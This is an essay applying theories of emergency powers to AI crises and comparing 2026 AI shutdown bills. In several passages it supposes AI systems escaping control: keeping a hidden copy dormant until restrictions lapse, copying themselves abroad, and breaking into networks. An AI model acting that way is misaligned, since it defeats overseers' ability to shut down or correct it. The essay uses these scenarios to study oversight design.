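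Another objection starts from Posner and Vermeule's own theory of credibility. In *Law and the President*, Pildes (2012) argues that a president who needs public trust has a strong reason to obey the law, because people tend to take lawbreaking as a sign of bad motives. If so, law restrains presidents through public opinion, which Posner and Vermeule consider an effective restraint. They can answer that the public cares less about legality when it is frightened, and that a popular president can then break a law with little consequence. That answer is plausible for the autumn of 2001, but it concedes that legal limits have some force the rest of the time.

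Mortenson (2014), in *Law Matters, Even to the Executive*, argues that legal rules regularly lead presidents to act against their own policy priorities. He says a president can break the law in secret, just as a driver can run a stop sign at night, but this doesn't show that the sign has no effect. Posner and Vermeule suggest at one point that law might matter if powerful people adopted it as a priority. Mortenson replies that this concedes their case, since nobody thought law enforced itself. He also worries that if prominent scholars keep telling officials that law is irrelevant, they may come to believe it.

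Posner and Vermeule rely on Scheuerman for Schmitt's claim that legislatures come too late. Scheuerman agrees that acceleration favors executives, but he wants legal forms that can cope with speed. Posner and Vermeule would reply that Congress has no motive to adopt such forms. But they also say that administrators come too late, because administrators have to respond to new dangers with statutes written long ago. Slow legislation is therefore a problem for the executive too, so a president who expects an AI crisis has some reason to want a statute beforehand, even one with limits.

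### The tariff case

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives presidents broad economic powers once they declare a national emergency. Posner and Vermeule note that Congress passed it to restrict a president's power to seize property in a crisis. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the act to impose tariffs. The American Society of International Law lists rates of up to 25 percent on goods from Canada and Mexico and up to 145 percent on certain Chinese goods, with a baseline of 10 percent for every trading partner.

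On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorize tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). According to ASIL's account, the Court relied on the Constitution's grant of taxing power to Congress. Trump had appointed two of the six justices in the majority.

Trump had announced the first of these tariffs in February 2025, so about a year passed before the final ruling. A trade court ruled against them in May 2025, but the government kept collecting them during its appeals. The Supreme Court heard the case on November 5, according to Supreme Court Case Tracker's *Learning Resources, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Donald J. Trump*, and took three and a half months to decide it. A year is quick for litigation that reaches the Supreme Court, but a ruling after a year would come too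 late to stop an emergency measure that does its damage in a week.

The tariff decision doesn't refute Posner and Vermeule's claim about fast crises. On their theory, judges defer while the public feels threatened and become bolder once that fear fades. Trade deficits had persisted for decades, and few people feared an imminent catastrophe. But *The Executive Unbound* also claims that law is a weak restraint in normal times, and the decision counts against that. The president badly wanted the tariffs and had declared emergencies to support them, but he lost because of what a statute meant.

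The Court decided only that the statute did not permit tariffs, so it did not have to decide whether the emergencies were real. Judges are more familiar with questions about what a statute permits. If Congress wants courts to enforce limits on an AI emergency power, a clear list of permitted acts may therefore help more than an elaborate definition of the emergency.

### What the thesis predicts for an AI crisis

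Posner and Vermeule name some events that would have proved them wrong. Congress could have rejected the bailout, or managed the purchases through its own committees, as it handled many spending decisions in the nineteenth century. It could also have responded to September 11 with a law restricting the president in future emergencies, such as the one Ackerman proposed and Vermeule has criticized. These tests are hard to meet, because if Congress grants half of what a president wants, a defender of the thesis can count that half as deference and the rest as pushback at the margins. Setting the tests for an AI crisis beforehand would be fairer to both sides.

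| Stage | What the thesis predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Before a major crisis | Congress sets no effective limits on the executive's response | A statute with a specific trigger, a list of permitted acts and an end date |
| First days | Officials use an old law with a different purpose, or claim power without one | Officials drop a measure they want because a statute forbids it |
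| First two months | Congress grants the core of what the executive requests | Congress refuses the core while the public still feels threatened |
| While the fear lasts | No court stops a central measure | A court stops one and the executive obeys |
| When a power expires | Congress renews most of it | Congress lets it lapse against the president's wishes |

The two-month period is somewhat arbitrary but generous, since Congress took only two weeks to pass the bailout. The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models fits the prediction about old laws, because officials relied on export controls. If Congress passed Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act before a major crisis, that would be only weak evidence against the thesis. The bill defines a trigger and provides for judicial review, but it gives the executive a new power with no end date. One success in the table would not settle the matter either,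 because Posner and Vermeule describe only tendencies.

The thesis is less certain if the crisis lasts only seconds. Posner and Vermeule explain executive dominance largely by the executive's ability to act first, but in such a crisis an automatic response would begin before the president could act. Their case would then depend on Congress's failure to require such a response beforehand. If Congress did require one, it would not need to find the will to enforce the rule during the emergency, whereas it does need to with the War Powers Resolution.

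A president could still order officials to switch the response off when there is no crisis, and Congress might again fail to object. Evidence about whether the law binds presidents could therefore come long before a crisis. If a popular president found a legally required halt expensive but left it on because the law required it, that would count against Posner and Vermeule's claim.

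## Ackerman's emergency constitution and its rising majorities

Ackerman's *The Emergency Constitution* proposes that an emergency lapse unless the legislature votes to continue it, with the required majority rising from vote to vote until it reaches 80 percent. At that point, 21 senators could end the emergency. Currently, Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to end a declared national emergency that the president wants to keep, so 34 senators can keep it in force.

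### A power meant to calm the public

Ackerman, a Yale law professor, was writing about terrorism after September 11. Most emergency clauses assume that the state is fighting for its survival, which Ackerman thinks is the wrong assumption for terrorism. Al-Qaeda might kill hundreds of thousands of people, but it could not set up its own government and police force. He worries more about politicians who answer each attack with harsher laws and leave them in place. He therefore wants an emergency power that lets the government reassure the public and prevent a second attack, and then expires.

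Ackerman discusses detention more than any other power. The security services could hold suspects for 45 to 60 days on weaker evidence than the criminal law requires. In *This Is Not a War*, a reply to his critics, Ackerman (2004) mentions other powers that Congress might add, such as temporarily closing businesses and restricting financial markets. A power to switch off an AI system or take over a data center would fit on that list.

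### The timetable

The executive could declare an emergency only after a large attack had happened. After a week or two of acting alone, it would need a simple majority of the legislature to continue the emergency for two or three months. Ackerman would then require a vote every two months, with the threshold rising in steps. In a shorter version for The American Prospect, he writes that he has no stake in these details.

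Here is how the votes would work in a chamber of 100 members, if everyone votes and each extension lasts two months:

| Stage | Votes needed to continue | Votes that can end it |
|---|---|---|
| First week | None | None |
| Next two months | 51 | 50 |
| Two months after that | 60 | 41 |
| Two months after that | 70 | 31 |
| Each further two months | 80 | 21 |

If members split 66 to 34 in favor of the emergency every time, it survives the first two votes and fails the third, a little over four months after it began. It ends even though nearly twice as many members want to keep it as want to end it. In a legislature with two houses, opponents need enough votes to block it in only one of them.

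Ackerman gives several reasons for letting so small a minority win. Six months in detention disrupts a life far more than a week does, so the case for it should be stronger. A ruling party might also exploit an emergency at election time, which is harder when extending the emergency requires the opposition's votes. The low threshold at the start also lets legislators who care about civil liberties vote for the emergency while their votes make no difference, then oppose it later without seeming weak on terrorism.

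A president who lost a vote might declare a new emergency the next day. To prevent this, Ackerman proposes in a footnote that the majority needed for a new emergency should fall by the same steps as it rose. If the old emergency had reached the 80 percent stage, a new one would need 80 percent at first, 70 percent after two months, and so on. This rule might also block a response to a different disaster a month later. Ackerman designed the scheme for occasional attacks and accepts that no legal structure could protect civil liberties if attacks became too frequent. AI incidents could also be too frequent for the scheme, since one security flaw may affect many systems within weeks.

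### Who gets the information, and who pays

Rising majorities give the executive a stronger motive to hide its mistakes, because embarrassing facts could cost it the votes it needs. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency. The chair would also come from the opposition, which would nominate three candidates and let the majority choose the least offensive. In a country like the United States, the opposition would be the party that does not hold the presidency, even if it controls Congress.

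The executive would have to give these committees complete and immediate access to its documents. The committees would decide how much to publish, and would report to the other legislators, in secret if necessary, before each vote. After the emergency, an inquiry with an opposition majority would have a year to produce a public report. In an AI emergency, the developer would hold many of the logs and test results, so the committees might need access to those as well.

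Ackerman would have agencies compensate the innocent people they detain from their own budgets. He thinks these detainees deserve it, and points out that Congress took until 1988 to offer $20,000 each to surviving Japanese Americans whom the government had interned during the Second World War. He also expects the cost to push agencies to find out quickly whom they have detained by mistake, though he admits that agencies might count on Congress to cover some of it.

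Judges would mostly stay out of the decision to declare an emergency, but they would enforce its end. Suppose the law requires 80 of 100 members to vote to continue an emergency, only 75 do, and the president carries on anyway. A court could rule on this by counting the votes, which suits judges better than weighing secret evidence about whether the country is still in danger. Ackerman accepts that a popular president might defy the court too.

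The scheme also puts some powers off limits, including censorship and changes to the laws that organize the branches of government. But Ackerman trusts such lists less than he trusts repeated votes, because a president can always find lawyers to stretch a text. Supporters of pre-authorization want to specify conditions and permitted acts carefully, but on his view that work is useful only if someone other than the executive has a say in whether the emergency continues.

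### A statute that a majority could repeal

Ackerman considers a constitutional amendment hopeless in the United States, so he proposes a framework statute, an ordinary law that sets the procedure for later decisions. Congress could repeal it by a simple majority. He imagines a Senate that votes 75 to 25 for another extension, falls short of the required 80 percent, and then tries to repeal the statute. He expects that some senators who would vote for two more months would hesitate to destroy a law that an earlier Congress passed in calmer times. He doesn't claim that their hesitation would always save the statute.

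A president might also avoid the scheme by using another law. Ackerman concludes that Congress would have to cut back existing powers until the emergency statute gave the president significantly more power than other laws did. Doing this for AI would take a lot of work. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to restrict two models, and a president who can do that has little reason to ask Congress for a power that expires after a week.

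### South Africa's section 37

South Africa's constitution already has a short escalator. Under section 37, a state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. Each extension can last up to three months. The first needs a simple majority, and each later one needs 60 percent of the Assembly's members. Since that threshold is a share of all members rather than of votes cast, staying away has the same effect as voting no.

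Ackerman's figures show the weakness of stopping at 60 percent. The African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats in South Africa's National Assembly in 1999, so it could have met a 60 percent requirement (240 seats) and extended an emergency indefinitely without help. It would have needed 14 members of other parties to reach 70 percent and 54 to reach 80 percent. How well an escalator protects a minority therefore depends on the size of the largest party, and the higher steps matter most in a country with one dominant party.

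Section 37 covers war, natural disaster and any "other public emergency" that threatens the life of the nation, which would probably include a severe AI crisis. Ackerman dislikes this breadth and prefers Canada's Emergencies Act, which treats four kinds of emergency separately. Parliament must renew a public order emergency every 30 days but a war emergency only every 120. A legislature that followed Canada's example could set a separate renewal schedule for AI emergencies.

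### Constitutional law and the panicked public

Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, find it unclear which powers the executive would receive and who would define them. They also object to setting ordinary constitutional law aside for a designated period. They argue that judges have built up a connected body of arguments about rights, partly through the security cases of the Cold War, and that it remains useful in an emergency. They also worry that past wrongs will be forgotten. In *Korematsu* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from a military area, and Tribe and Gudridge consider the memory of having justified such a wrong to be part of constitutional law.

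Ackerman replies that judges already lower their standards in a panic while claiming to apply the ordinary law, which leaves bad precedents. Later courts are less likely to treat a standard as normal if the law openly labels it as temporary. American lawyers took decades to turn against *Korematsu*, and another attack may come sooner than that. He seems right about the danger from precedents, but he says little here about which powers the executive should have, and he leaves many of them for Congress to settle.

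Tribe and Gudridge also suspect that the votes would become an empty exercise, or that members of a large majority would drive one another to extremes. They cite Cass Sunstein, whose research on juries found a similar effect. Ackerman answers that jurors are beginners who deliberate in isolation, while politicians regularly hear from people who disagree with them, who would include angry detainees freed after 45 days.

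Another worry is that a published law would give terrorists a guide to the government's response. Ackerman thinks that few terrorist commanders plan around their enemy's laws, and that none could predict exactly when an emergency would end. His answer is less reassuring if the adversary is an AI system trying to evade its controllers. Such a system might well have read the law and could keep a hidden copy of itself inactive until the restrictions lapsed, although it still wouldn't know how the legislators would vote.

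Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, makes the moral objection that detaining people without suspicion to calm a panicked public treats them as means to "a dubious public relations end". Ackerman denies that he would allow detention without suspicion, since a prosecutor would have to tell a judge the grounds soon after the arrest. He adds that detention is meant to prevent a second attack as well as to reassure people, and compares it to a quarantine. If a virus escaped from a laboratory and took 60 days to show up in tests, he argues, most people would accept confining the neighbors for 60 days, even if each of them was probably healthy.

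The comparison works only if detention prevents attacks, and Cole takes the history of American mass detentions as evidence that it does not. His objection matters less for AI, because shutting down a model confines nobody. A shutdown might still harm people who depend on the model and who have also done nothing wrong.

Cole also points out that different powers may need different time limits. Ackerman insists on a single vote on all the powers together, so that the public can see who is responsible. This could work badly for AI, because legislators who wanted to keep one dangerous model switched off would also have to let the government keep control of every data center it had taken over.

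### Would Congress ever pass it?

Vermeule argues that the politics that make the scheme necessary also prevent its adoption. Legislators who give frightened presidents whatever they ask for are unlikely to pass a law that stops them from doing so, and legislators independent enough to pass it may not need it much.

Ackerman considered a version of this problem in 2004 and argued that Congress could act in a quiet period, before the next attack. He hoped the Supreme Court would first reject President Bush's claim that he could detain suspects on his own authority, because a president without that power would have a reason to bargain. That June the Court ruled that detainees could contest their detention, but it did not decide Bush's claim, and Congress never passed the statute. Ackerman had also admitted that Congress might respond to his idea with a sweeping grant of power instead.

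So Vermeule has been right about the United States so far. South Africa is a counterexample, but its drafters adopted rising majorities while writing a new constitution after years of abusive emergency rule, an unusual opportunity. A Federalist Society speaker biography says a later book by Ackerman served as a basis for French reform of emergency powers, but such a biography is weak evidence of influence.

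### Breaking the law openly

Oren Gross, another legal scholar, proposed a rival model in *Chaos and Rules* (2003). Under his model, officials should break the law when it does not allow what an emergency requires, admit it publicly, and accept the consequences. The public can then ratify their actions or leave them to face legal liability. Steve Vladeck, a law professor, illustrates the idea with a driver who runs a red light to get a loved one to the emergency room. The driver had a good reason but should still get the ticket.

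Gross's model is attractive because it leaves the law unchanged. Nobody has to pretend that an illegal detention was lawful, so no court creates a precedent for the next one. The model also incorporates Schmitt's point that the rules will not cover every emergency. But unlike Schmitt's sovereign, an official in Gross's model has no authority to suspend the law and may end up in court for breaking it.

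Ackerman finds this too risky, because officials who have learned to treat lawbreaking as a virtue may stir up more panic and make their rule permanent. He also thinks approval after the fact is not enough, and wants legislators to keep voting while the emergency continues.

Gross's model has a clear advantage at machine speed because it does not depend on anyone having written the right statute. An engineer at a public agency who sees AI agents spreading through a network can disconnect it without legal authority and admit it afterward. But she has to decide within minutes, on poor evidence, whether to risk her career, and many people in her position would call a lawyer first. If she succeeds, the public may never learn how bad the disaster would have been, so she could lose the argument for ratification because she prevented it. The model also does little for automatic responses, because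 somebody has to install a circuit breaker before any emergency, when there is no necessity to excuse breaking the law.

### Before the first vote

Ackerman's timetable has little bearing on the first hour of a crisis. It lets the executive act alone for a week, and although that is short for a legislature, a lot can happen on a computer network in that time. OpenAI's models spent four days loose after breaking into Hugging Face, and all four could have passed before Congress had to vote. The scheme also would not have settled who could act if the president was asleep, or whether a machine could act without human approval.

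Another difficulty is that Ackerman's emergency powers can begin only after an attack. He chose this rule because security services can always find a reason to warn of danger, while nobody can dispute that a major attack has happened. But an escaped AI system may do nothing visible for days, and by the time it causes a disaster, it may be too late to contain it.

Ackerman did not mean his scheme for threats to the state's existence either, and he allows that a blank check for the executive may be a plausible response to those. A permanent loss of control over powerful AI could be such a threat, so he does not answer Schmitt for the worst case. He has a better answer for AI crises that a country survives, and all AI crises so far have been of this kind.

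In those crises, the escalator matters for measures that last. Suppose the government takes over the country's large data centers on March 1 to search for copies of a dangerous system. To keep control of them, it would need a majority vote by March 8, 60 percent by about May 8, 70 percent by July 8 and 80 percent by September 8. By then the search might be over, but the government would have found other uses for the computers. The value of emergency control of computing to whoever holds it is a good reason to make that control harder to keep over time.

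The escalator is less suited to a shutdown lasting weeks. It protects unpopular detainees, who have few allies in the legislature, but an AI developer may be rich and have millions of customers. The developer would need to win over only 21 senators to end a shutdown that the other 79 supported. When a terrorism emergency ends, prosecutors can still charge a suspect under the ordinary criminal law. If no ordinary law keeps a dangerous AI system switched off, its developer could turn it back on when the emergency ends.

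Ackerman also criticizes Poland's constitution, which allows an emergency of 90 days and a single extension of 60. He thinks an absolute limit encourages officials to break the law if the danger persists, and that his own scheme avoids this because an overwhelming majority can always extend the emergency. But a danger can be real even when fewer than 80 percent of legislators think it is. Congress would do better to use the months of the emergency to pass an ordinary safety law, which needs no such majority and could apply after the emergency ended.

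Some emergency actions can't be undone by the time the legislature votes on them. An official might order a company to delete the only copy of a model, or cut the power to a data center that a hospital relies on. Even if the legislature unanimously condemned the order a week later, that could not restore the model or bring back any patients who died. Failing to act can be just as irreversible if an AI system copies itself abroad in the first ten minutes.

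For these cases, only the backward-looking parts of Ackerman's scheme still apply. An inquiry could establish what happened, and an agency could compensate those harmed by its mistakes. The compensation might be large, since a system at the $500 million revenue threshold in Lieu's bill would lose about $19 million in a two-week shutdown. An official who expected the agency to owe that much might investigate faster once the system was off, as Ackerman hopes, or might wait too long before switching it off.

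## The case for emergency responses authorized in advance

Ackerman's rules do little in the first week of an emergency, so a government that needs to act in the first hour has to rely on arrangements it made earlier. Niccolò Machiavelli considered a slower version of this problem in the *Discourses on Livy*, written in the 1510s. He argued that republics act slowly because no council or magistrate can do much alone, and agreement among them takes time. In his view, a republic with no lawful way to act quickly in a sudden danger must either keep its laws and be ruined or break them to survive.

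### An ordinary procedure for extraordinary danger

Machiavelli thought that breaking the law set a bad example even when it worked. The first people to do it may have good reasons, but others with worse motives will later use the same excuse. This is also an objection to Gross's hope that officials who break the law openly will leave it intact, because Machiavelli would expect people to remember mainly that somebody broke the law and became a hero.

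Machiavelli therefore wanted republics to have an established procedure for emergencies, and in book I, chapter 34 he defended the Roman dictatorship as a good example. The dictator could choose the remedy without consulting anyone, but only for the danger that had led to his appointment. He could not reduce the authority of the Senate or the people, or replace the city's institutions. Machiavelli denied that the office had led to Caesar's tyranny. He wrote that powerful men would have found another title if the Romans had never had that of dictator.

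That last argument is a little too simple. In 82 BC, Sulla revived the office of dictator without its time limit, after 120 years in which the Romans had appointed no one to it. He might have seized power anyway, but the office's old and respected title probably helped him.

Machiavelli also wrote that a republic is not perfect unless its laws provide for every accident. Taken literally, that is impossible, as Schmitt thought. But the Roman arrangement that Machiavelli admired settled only who would choose the dictator and what the dictator must leave alone, and it let him decide the remedy. Supporters of pre-authorization for AI also want some of the remedies prepared in advance.

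### Doing the thinking early

Elaine Scarry, a professor of English at Harvard, argues in *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011) that governments exploit a false choice between thinking and quick action. People who believe there is no time to think will hand the decision to whoever claims to be able to act. In Scarry's view, they can think beforehand and practice what they decide until they can do it under pressure.

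Scarry's simplest example is CPR. A bystander who sees a stranger collapse does not have to work out how hard or how fast to press on the chest, because doctors have studied those questions for decades and the bystander may have practiced on a dummy. Her other examples are agreements among Canadian communities to help one another in a disaster, Switzerland's nuclear shelters, and the constitutional rule that Congress must declare war.

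An engineer who sees AI agents spreading through a network could isolate the affected machines before anyone knows whether the cause is a fault, a thief or the system's own plan, just as a rescuer can start chest compressions without knowing why the heart stopped. Unneeded chest compressions rarely do serious harm, but isolating the wrong network could cut a hospital off from its patients' records.

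The rule about declaring war, by contrast, is meant to slow a government down. An agreement made in advance can forbid actions as well as prepare them. For example, a statute on AI emergencies could let an engineer disconnect a server immediately but forbid a minister to take over a newspaper's computers, however urgent the minister thinks it is.

Scarry's argument depends on practice as well as agreement. Like a first-aid manual that nobody has opened, a shutdown law that nobody has rehearsed saves very few people.

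### Emergency government as office work

*The Government of Emergency* (2021), by the social scientists Stephen Collier and Andrew Lakoff, describes how American officials tried to prepare a whole country in this way. It follows government planners from the Depression through the Second World War into the Cold War. The planners identified systems the country could not do without, such as electricity and transport, and looked for their weak points. They also worked out which agency would do what after an attack, and prepared the legal authority for it.

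Civil servants did much of this work in offices, with lists and maps. Collier and Lakoff treat it as an alternative to the idea that emergency government operates outside the law. They argue that American officials spent decades trying to make a democracy quick enough to survive a catastrophe without a dictator.

They did not entirely succeed. In June 1955 the government rehearsed a nuclear attack on dozens of American cities in Operation Alert. President Eisenhower surprised many officials by proclaiming martial law as part of the exercise. This is some evidence for Schmitt, because years of planning had not stopped a president from invoking an exceptional power in the first big test. But the officials learned about the problem from a rehearsal, when they still had time to work on it.

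During these decades, Congress also passed many emergency statutes with no time limit, which shows that people can set up an emergency power in advance without planning how it will end.

### What the law has to settle

Schmitt argued that because legislators cannot foresee the exception, they can at most name who will deal with it. Supporters of pre-authorization can accept that legislators lack this foresight. They answer that a law need not foresee each event if it settles who may act, what they may do, what limits apply and who will review their actions afterward.

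The list of permitted acts is the hardest part to defend, since Schmitt thought nobody could spell out in advance how to end an extreme emergency. But a government can do only a few things quickly to a computer system: slow it down, cut its connections, stop it from running or turn off the power. These would still be the main things to try if an AI system went wrong in a way nobody had imagined, as it might. The law already gives firefighters this kind of advance permission, allowing them to break down doors even though nobody knows which house will burn next or why.

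The answer is weaker if none of the permitted acts works. Suppose an AI system has copied itself to computers in a country whose government refuses to help. An official might want to sabotage those computers, which the statute does not allow. A decisionist could call this the real exception. Supporters of pre-authorization have no prepared response to it and can say only that the official must ask the legislature for more power, or break the law and face the consequences. But the official's authority would not be unlimited, because the official would still be working under a time limit and have to answer to a court.

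This answer to Schmitt also depends on careful drafting. A statute that lets a minister take "any necessary action" does little more than name who will act, and Schmitt already accepted that a law could do that.

### The AI powers as drafted

Several people tried to draft such powers in 2026. A dash in the table marks a detail missing from announcements and press accounts of the draft.

| Proposal | Who acts | Permitted acts | Duration | Review | Penalties |
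|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (U.S. House bill, July 2026) | Secretary of Homeland Security, consulting two other officials | Order proportionate action, up to a shutdown | No end date | Reconsideration by the Secretary; federal appeals court | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order |
| Amendment NC12 (UK, June 2026) | Secretary of State | Shut down data centers or AI systems in them | No end date | Report to Parliament within seven days; High Court in some cases | Criminal offense |
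| FRONTIER Act (U.S. House bill, July 2026 version) | Secretary of Commerce | Suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one; renewable | Expedited hearing; federal courts | Up to $10 million per violation per day; criminal if willful |
| SAFE AI Act (U.S. discussion draft, December 2026) | Secretary of Commerce | Halt a model in an emergency | — | — | Civil penalties |
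| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Commerce Department, through a federal judge | Block a model's release or use | — | The judge decides first | — |

Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. In their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they object that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" to shut down Anthropic's models. The bill has not yet become law. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, report that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue". His support for the idea may not extend to this bill.

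The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would require a company to be able to cut off a single account, end all users' access or shut a system down. The Secretary would also consider requiring gentler options, such as disabling one capability or moving a service to an earlier version of the model. The last option could matter a great deal to a hospital that relies on the service. A company that received an order would have to preserve the model, so a mistaken shutdown would at least not destroy the only copy. The company would also have to preserve the model's activity records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed, and the government would then check that it had.

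The bill does not strictly limit what the Secretary may order. It allows "action proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident and lists measures only as examples, so the limit depends on how a court interprets "proportionate."

The penalty of $20 million a day looks severe for a company at the bill's revenue threshold of $500 million a year, which earns about $1.4 million a day. It would be less severe for the largest developers. In October, Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) linked to a report that put Anthropic's revenue at $65 billion a year, or about $178 million a day. The Secretary would also have to hold a hearing before imposing the penalty, so it could not force anyone to act in the first hour. The Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the order, but that would also take time.

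In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed "last-resort powers" over data centers in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, supported the amendment. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists it among the many amendments before the House of Commons at report stage on June 16.

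Sobel's amendment would let regulations create a power to shut things down, so Parliament would settle the outline and leave much of the detail to the government. If an operator broke the regulations, or seemed about to, the government could close premises, turn off systems or take "any other action necessary" to control the risk. This is very close to the kind of clause that names an actor and leaves the rest open. But the amendment would also let the operator ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or order compensation.

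The same part of the amendment would let the minister designate someone else to act, which none of the American proposals clearly does. This is a limited form of predelegation because it covers only enforcement, and the minister would still make the first decision to shut down a data center.

The FRONTIER Act has the clearest time limits. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes a version in which the Secretary of Commerce could issue a 45-day provisional order on a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days. A model could therefore be off for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding. The Secretary could then renew the order alone, whereas Ackerman would by that point require 70 percent of the legislature to agree to an extension.

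Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as one of three serious proposals before Congress in early December. Another is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A licensing system avoids part of the problem of speed because the model stays unreleased while officials decide whether to approve it. Licensing is less useful once a model is running, or if a model escapes during development.

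Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November and released the draft text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs describes a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies.

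The power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately, but most of the draft's other measures would not begin for 18 months. If the evaluators also have to wait, the Secretary would be able to halt a model long before having people in place to notice that one needed halting. This may still be better than delaying the halting power until the evaluators are ready.

California separately published recommendations on November 18 that include baseline safety standards set by the state. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* lists them among proposals that would allow emergency shutdowns, and notes that none has become law.

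### Before the order or after it

The proposals differ most in when someone reviews the official's decision. Under Lieu's bill, a company must obey an order before challenging it. The FRONTIER Act also lets the Secretary act first, but the developer can get an expedited hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order. The Secretary must also lift the order once the developer has met the stated conditions or the risk has passed.

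Anthropic's draft bill would require a judge's approval before the government could block a model. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on October 16 that it was circulating the draft. If outside evaluators found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal court to block the model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators.

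The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model running. This seems a serious flaw, since the judge can hardly weigh the two harms against each other if the law mentions only one. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, has said the company will revise the draft's limits on state law, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

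Requiring a judge's approval before the government acts is reasonable when evaluators have found a worrying ability in a model that has not yet been released, because the developer can wait while the government prepares its case. It works poorly for a system that is already spreading, because the government would have to present a detailed argument about events that nobody yet understands. A statute could let an official stop a running system for two or three days without a judge's approval and require approval for anything longer.

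### A power that invites use

Authorizing emergency powers in advance may tempt officials to use them. A president who disliked an AI company could treat an embarrassing incident as an emergency, and a company facing $20 million a day in penalties might obey first and sue later. A threat alone might persuade the company to change its product, and then there would be no order for a court to review.

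But officials can also misuse powers that Congress wrote for other purposes. The Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June without any law on AI emergencies. Hashim thinks the company's draft reflects its experience of being "targeted by a capricious executive branch". If Congress didn't write a new power, officials would still be tempted to misuse the old ones, which have fewer conditions attached.

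A new emergency power helps most if it replaces the existing ones. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have made its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft would similarly stop other federal agencies from suspending models. This is roughly what Ackerman wanted when he argued that Congress would have to cut back existing powers before presidents would accept a limited one. If Congress passed such a rule before a major crisis, that would be fairly good evidence against Posner and Vermeule.

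Lieu's bill contains no such rule, so it would add a power and leave export controls as they are. An official can sometimes avoid even an exclusive procedure by giving a different reason for acting. If the law covers catastrophic risk, for example, the official can cite foreign access instead.

Making the government pay for its mistakes could also discourage misuse. Sobel's amendment would allow compensation in some cases, but Lieu's bill includes none for a company the Secretary shuts down by mistake.

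### Hosted models and downloaded ones

A shutdown order works best against a hosted model, which runs on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Users send it requests over the internet, so the operator can stop it for everyone at once. But some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with suitable computers can then download the weights and run a private copy, which the developer can't shut down.

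Lieu's bill mainly covers hosted models. It applies to companies that offer a system through an interface, a hosted service or something similar, so it probably wouldn't cover a developer that only published weights. It could cover a cloud company that hosted someone else's downloadable model, if the company earned enough from that model. The Secretary would have to update the definitions regularly and consider how developers make weights available, and so might extend the law to developers that publish weights. But no regulation could give developers control over copies that other people run on their own computers.

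Sobel's amendment instead gives the government power over the data center. If an AI system in a British data center caused the emergency, the minister could shut it down even if its developer had published the weights. But the amendment covers only systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. It might not cover a criminal's private copy on rented servers, and the minister could not shut down a copy in another country.

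This objection limits what a shutdown power can do, but it can still be valuable. An AI agent can break into computers on three continents while the model directing it is still running on its developer's servers, and switching off the model would then stop the agent everywhere. If the agent has already copied the model's weights to other machines, the shutdown order would come too late. How useful the power is therefore depends partly on how quickly someone can use it, and most of the proposals do little to make that faster.

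### Drills, contact lines and restarting

Somani and colleagues' 2025 RAND study divides preparation for a loss of control into detecting an incident, escalating it to people who can act, and containing the damage. Most of the bills focus on the containment order. Under Lieu's bill, a shutdown at two in the morning would involve the Secretary of Homeland Security, the director of the agency responsible for cybersecurity, the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Someone would have to reach all four, and the bill does not specify what happens if one of them doesn't answer.

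Sobel's amendment covers these practical matters in more detail. Regulations under it would have to require data center operators to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, provide secure channels for the minister's orders, and hold regular emergency exercises. An exercise could reveal that the night staff don't recognize the minister's code, or that a backup system shares a power supply with the main system. Either problem could delay a shutdown by hours.

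Lieu's bill would direct the government to publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days, but it would not require anyone to rehearse a shutdown. Bureau of AI makes a related criticism of the American proposals, arguing that authorizing a shutdown is much easier than establishing whether the procedure has ever worked. These proposals fall short of Scarry's standard because they include the early thinking but not the practice.

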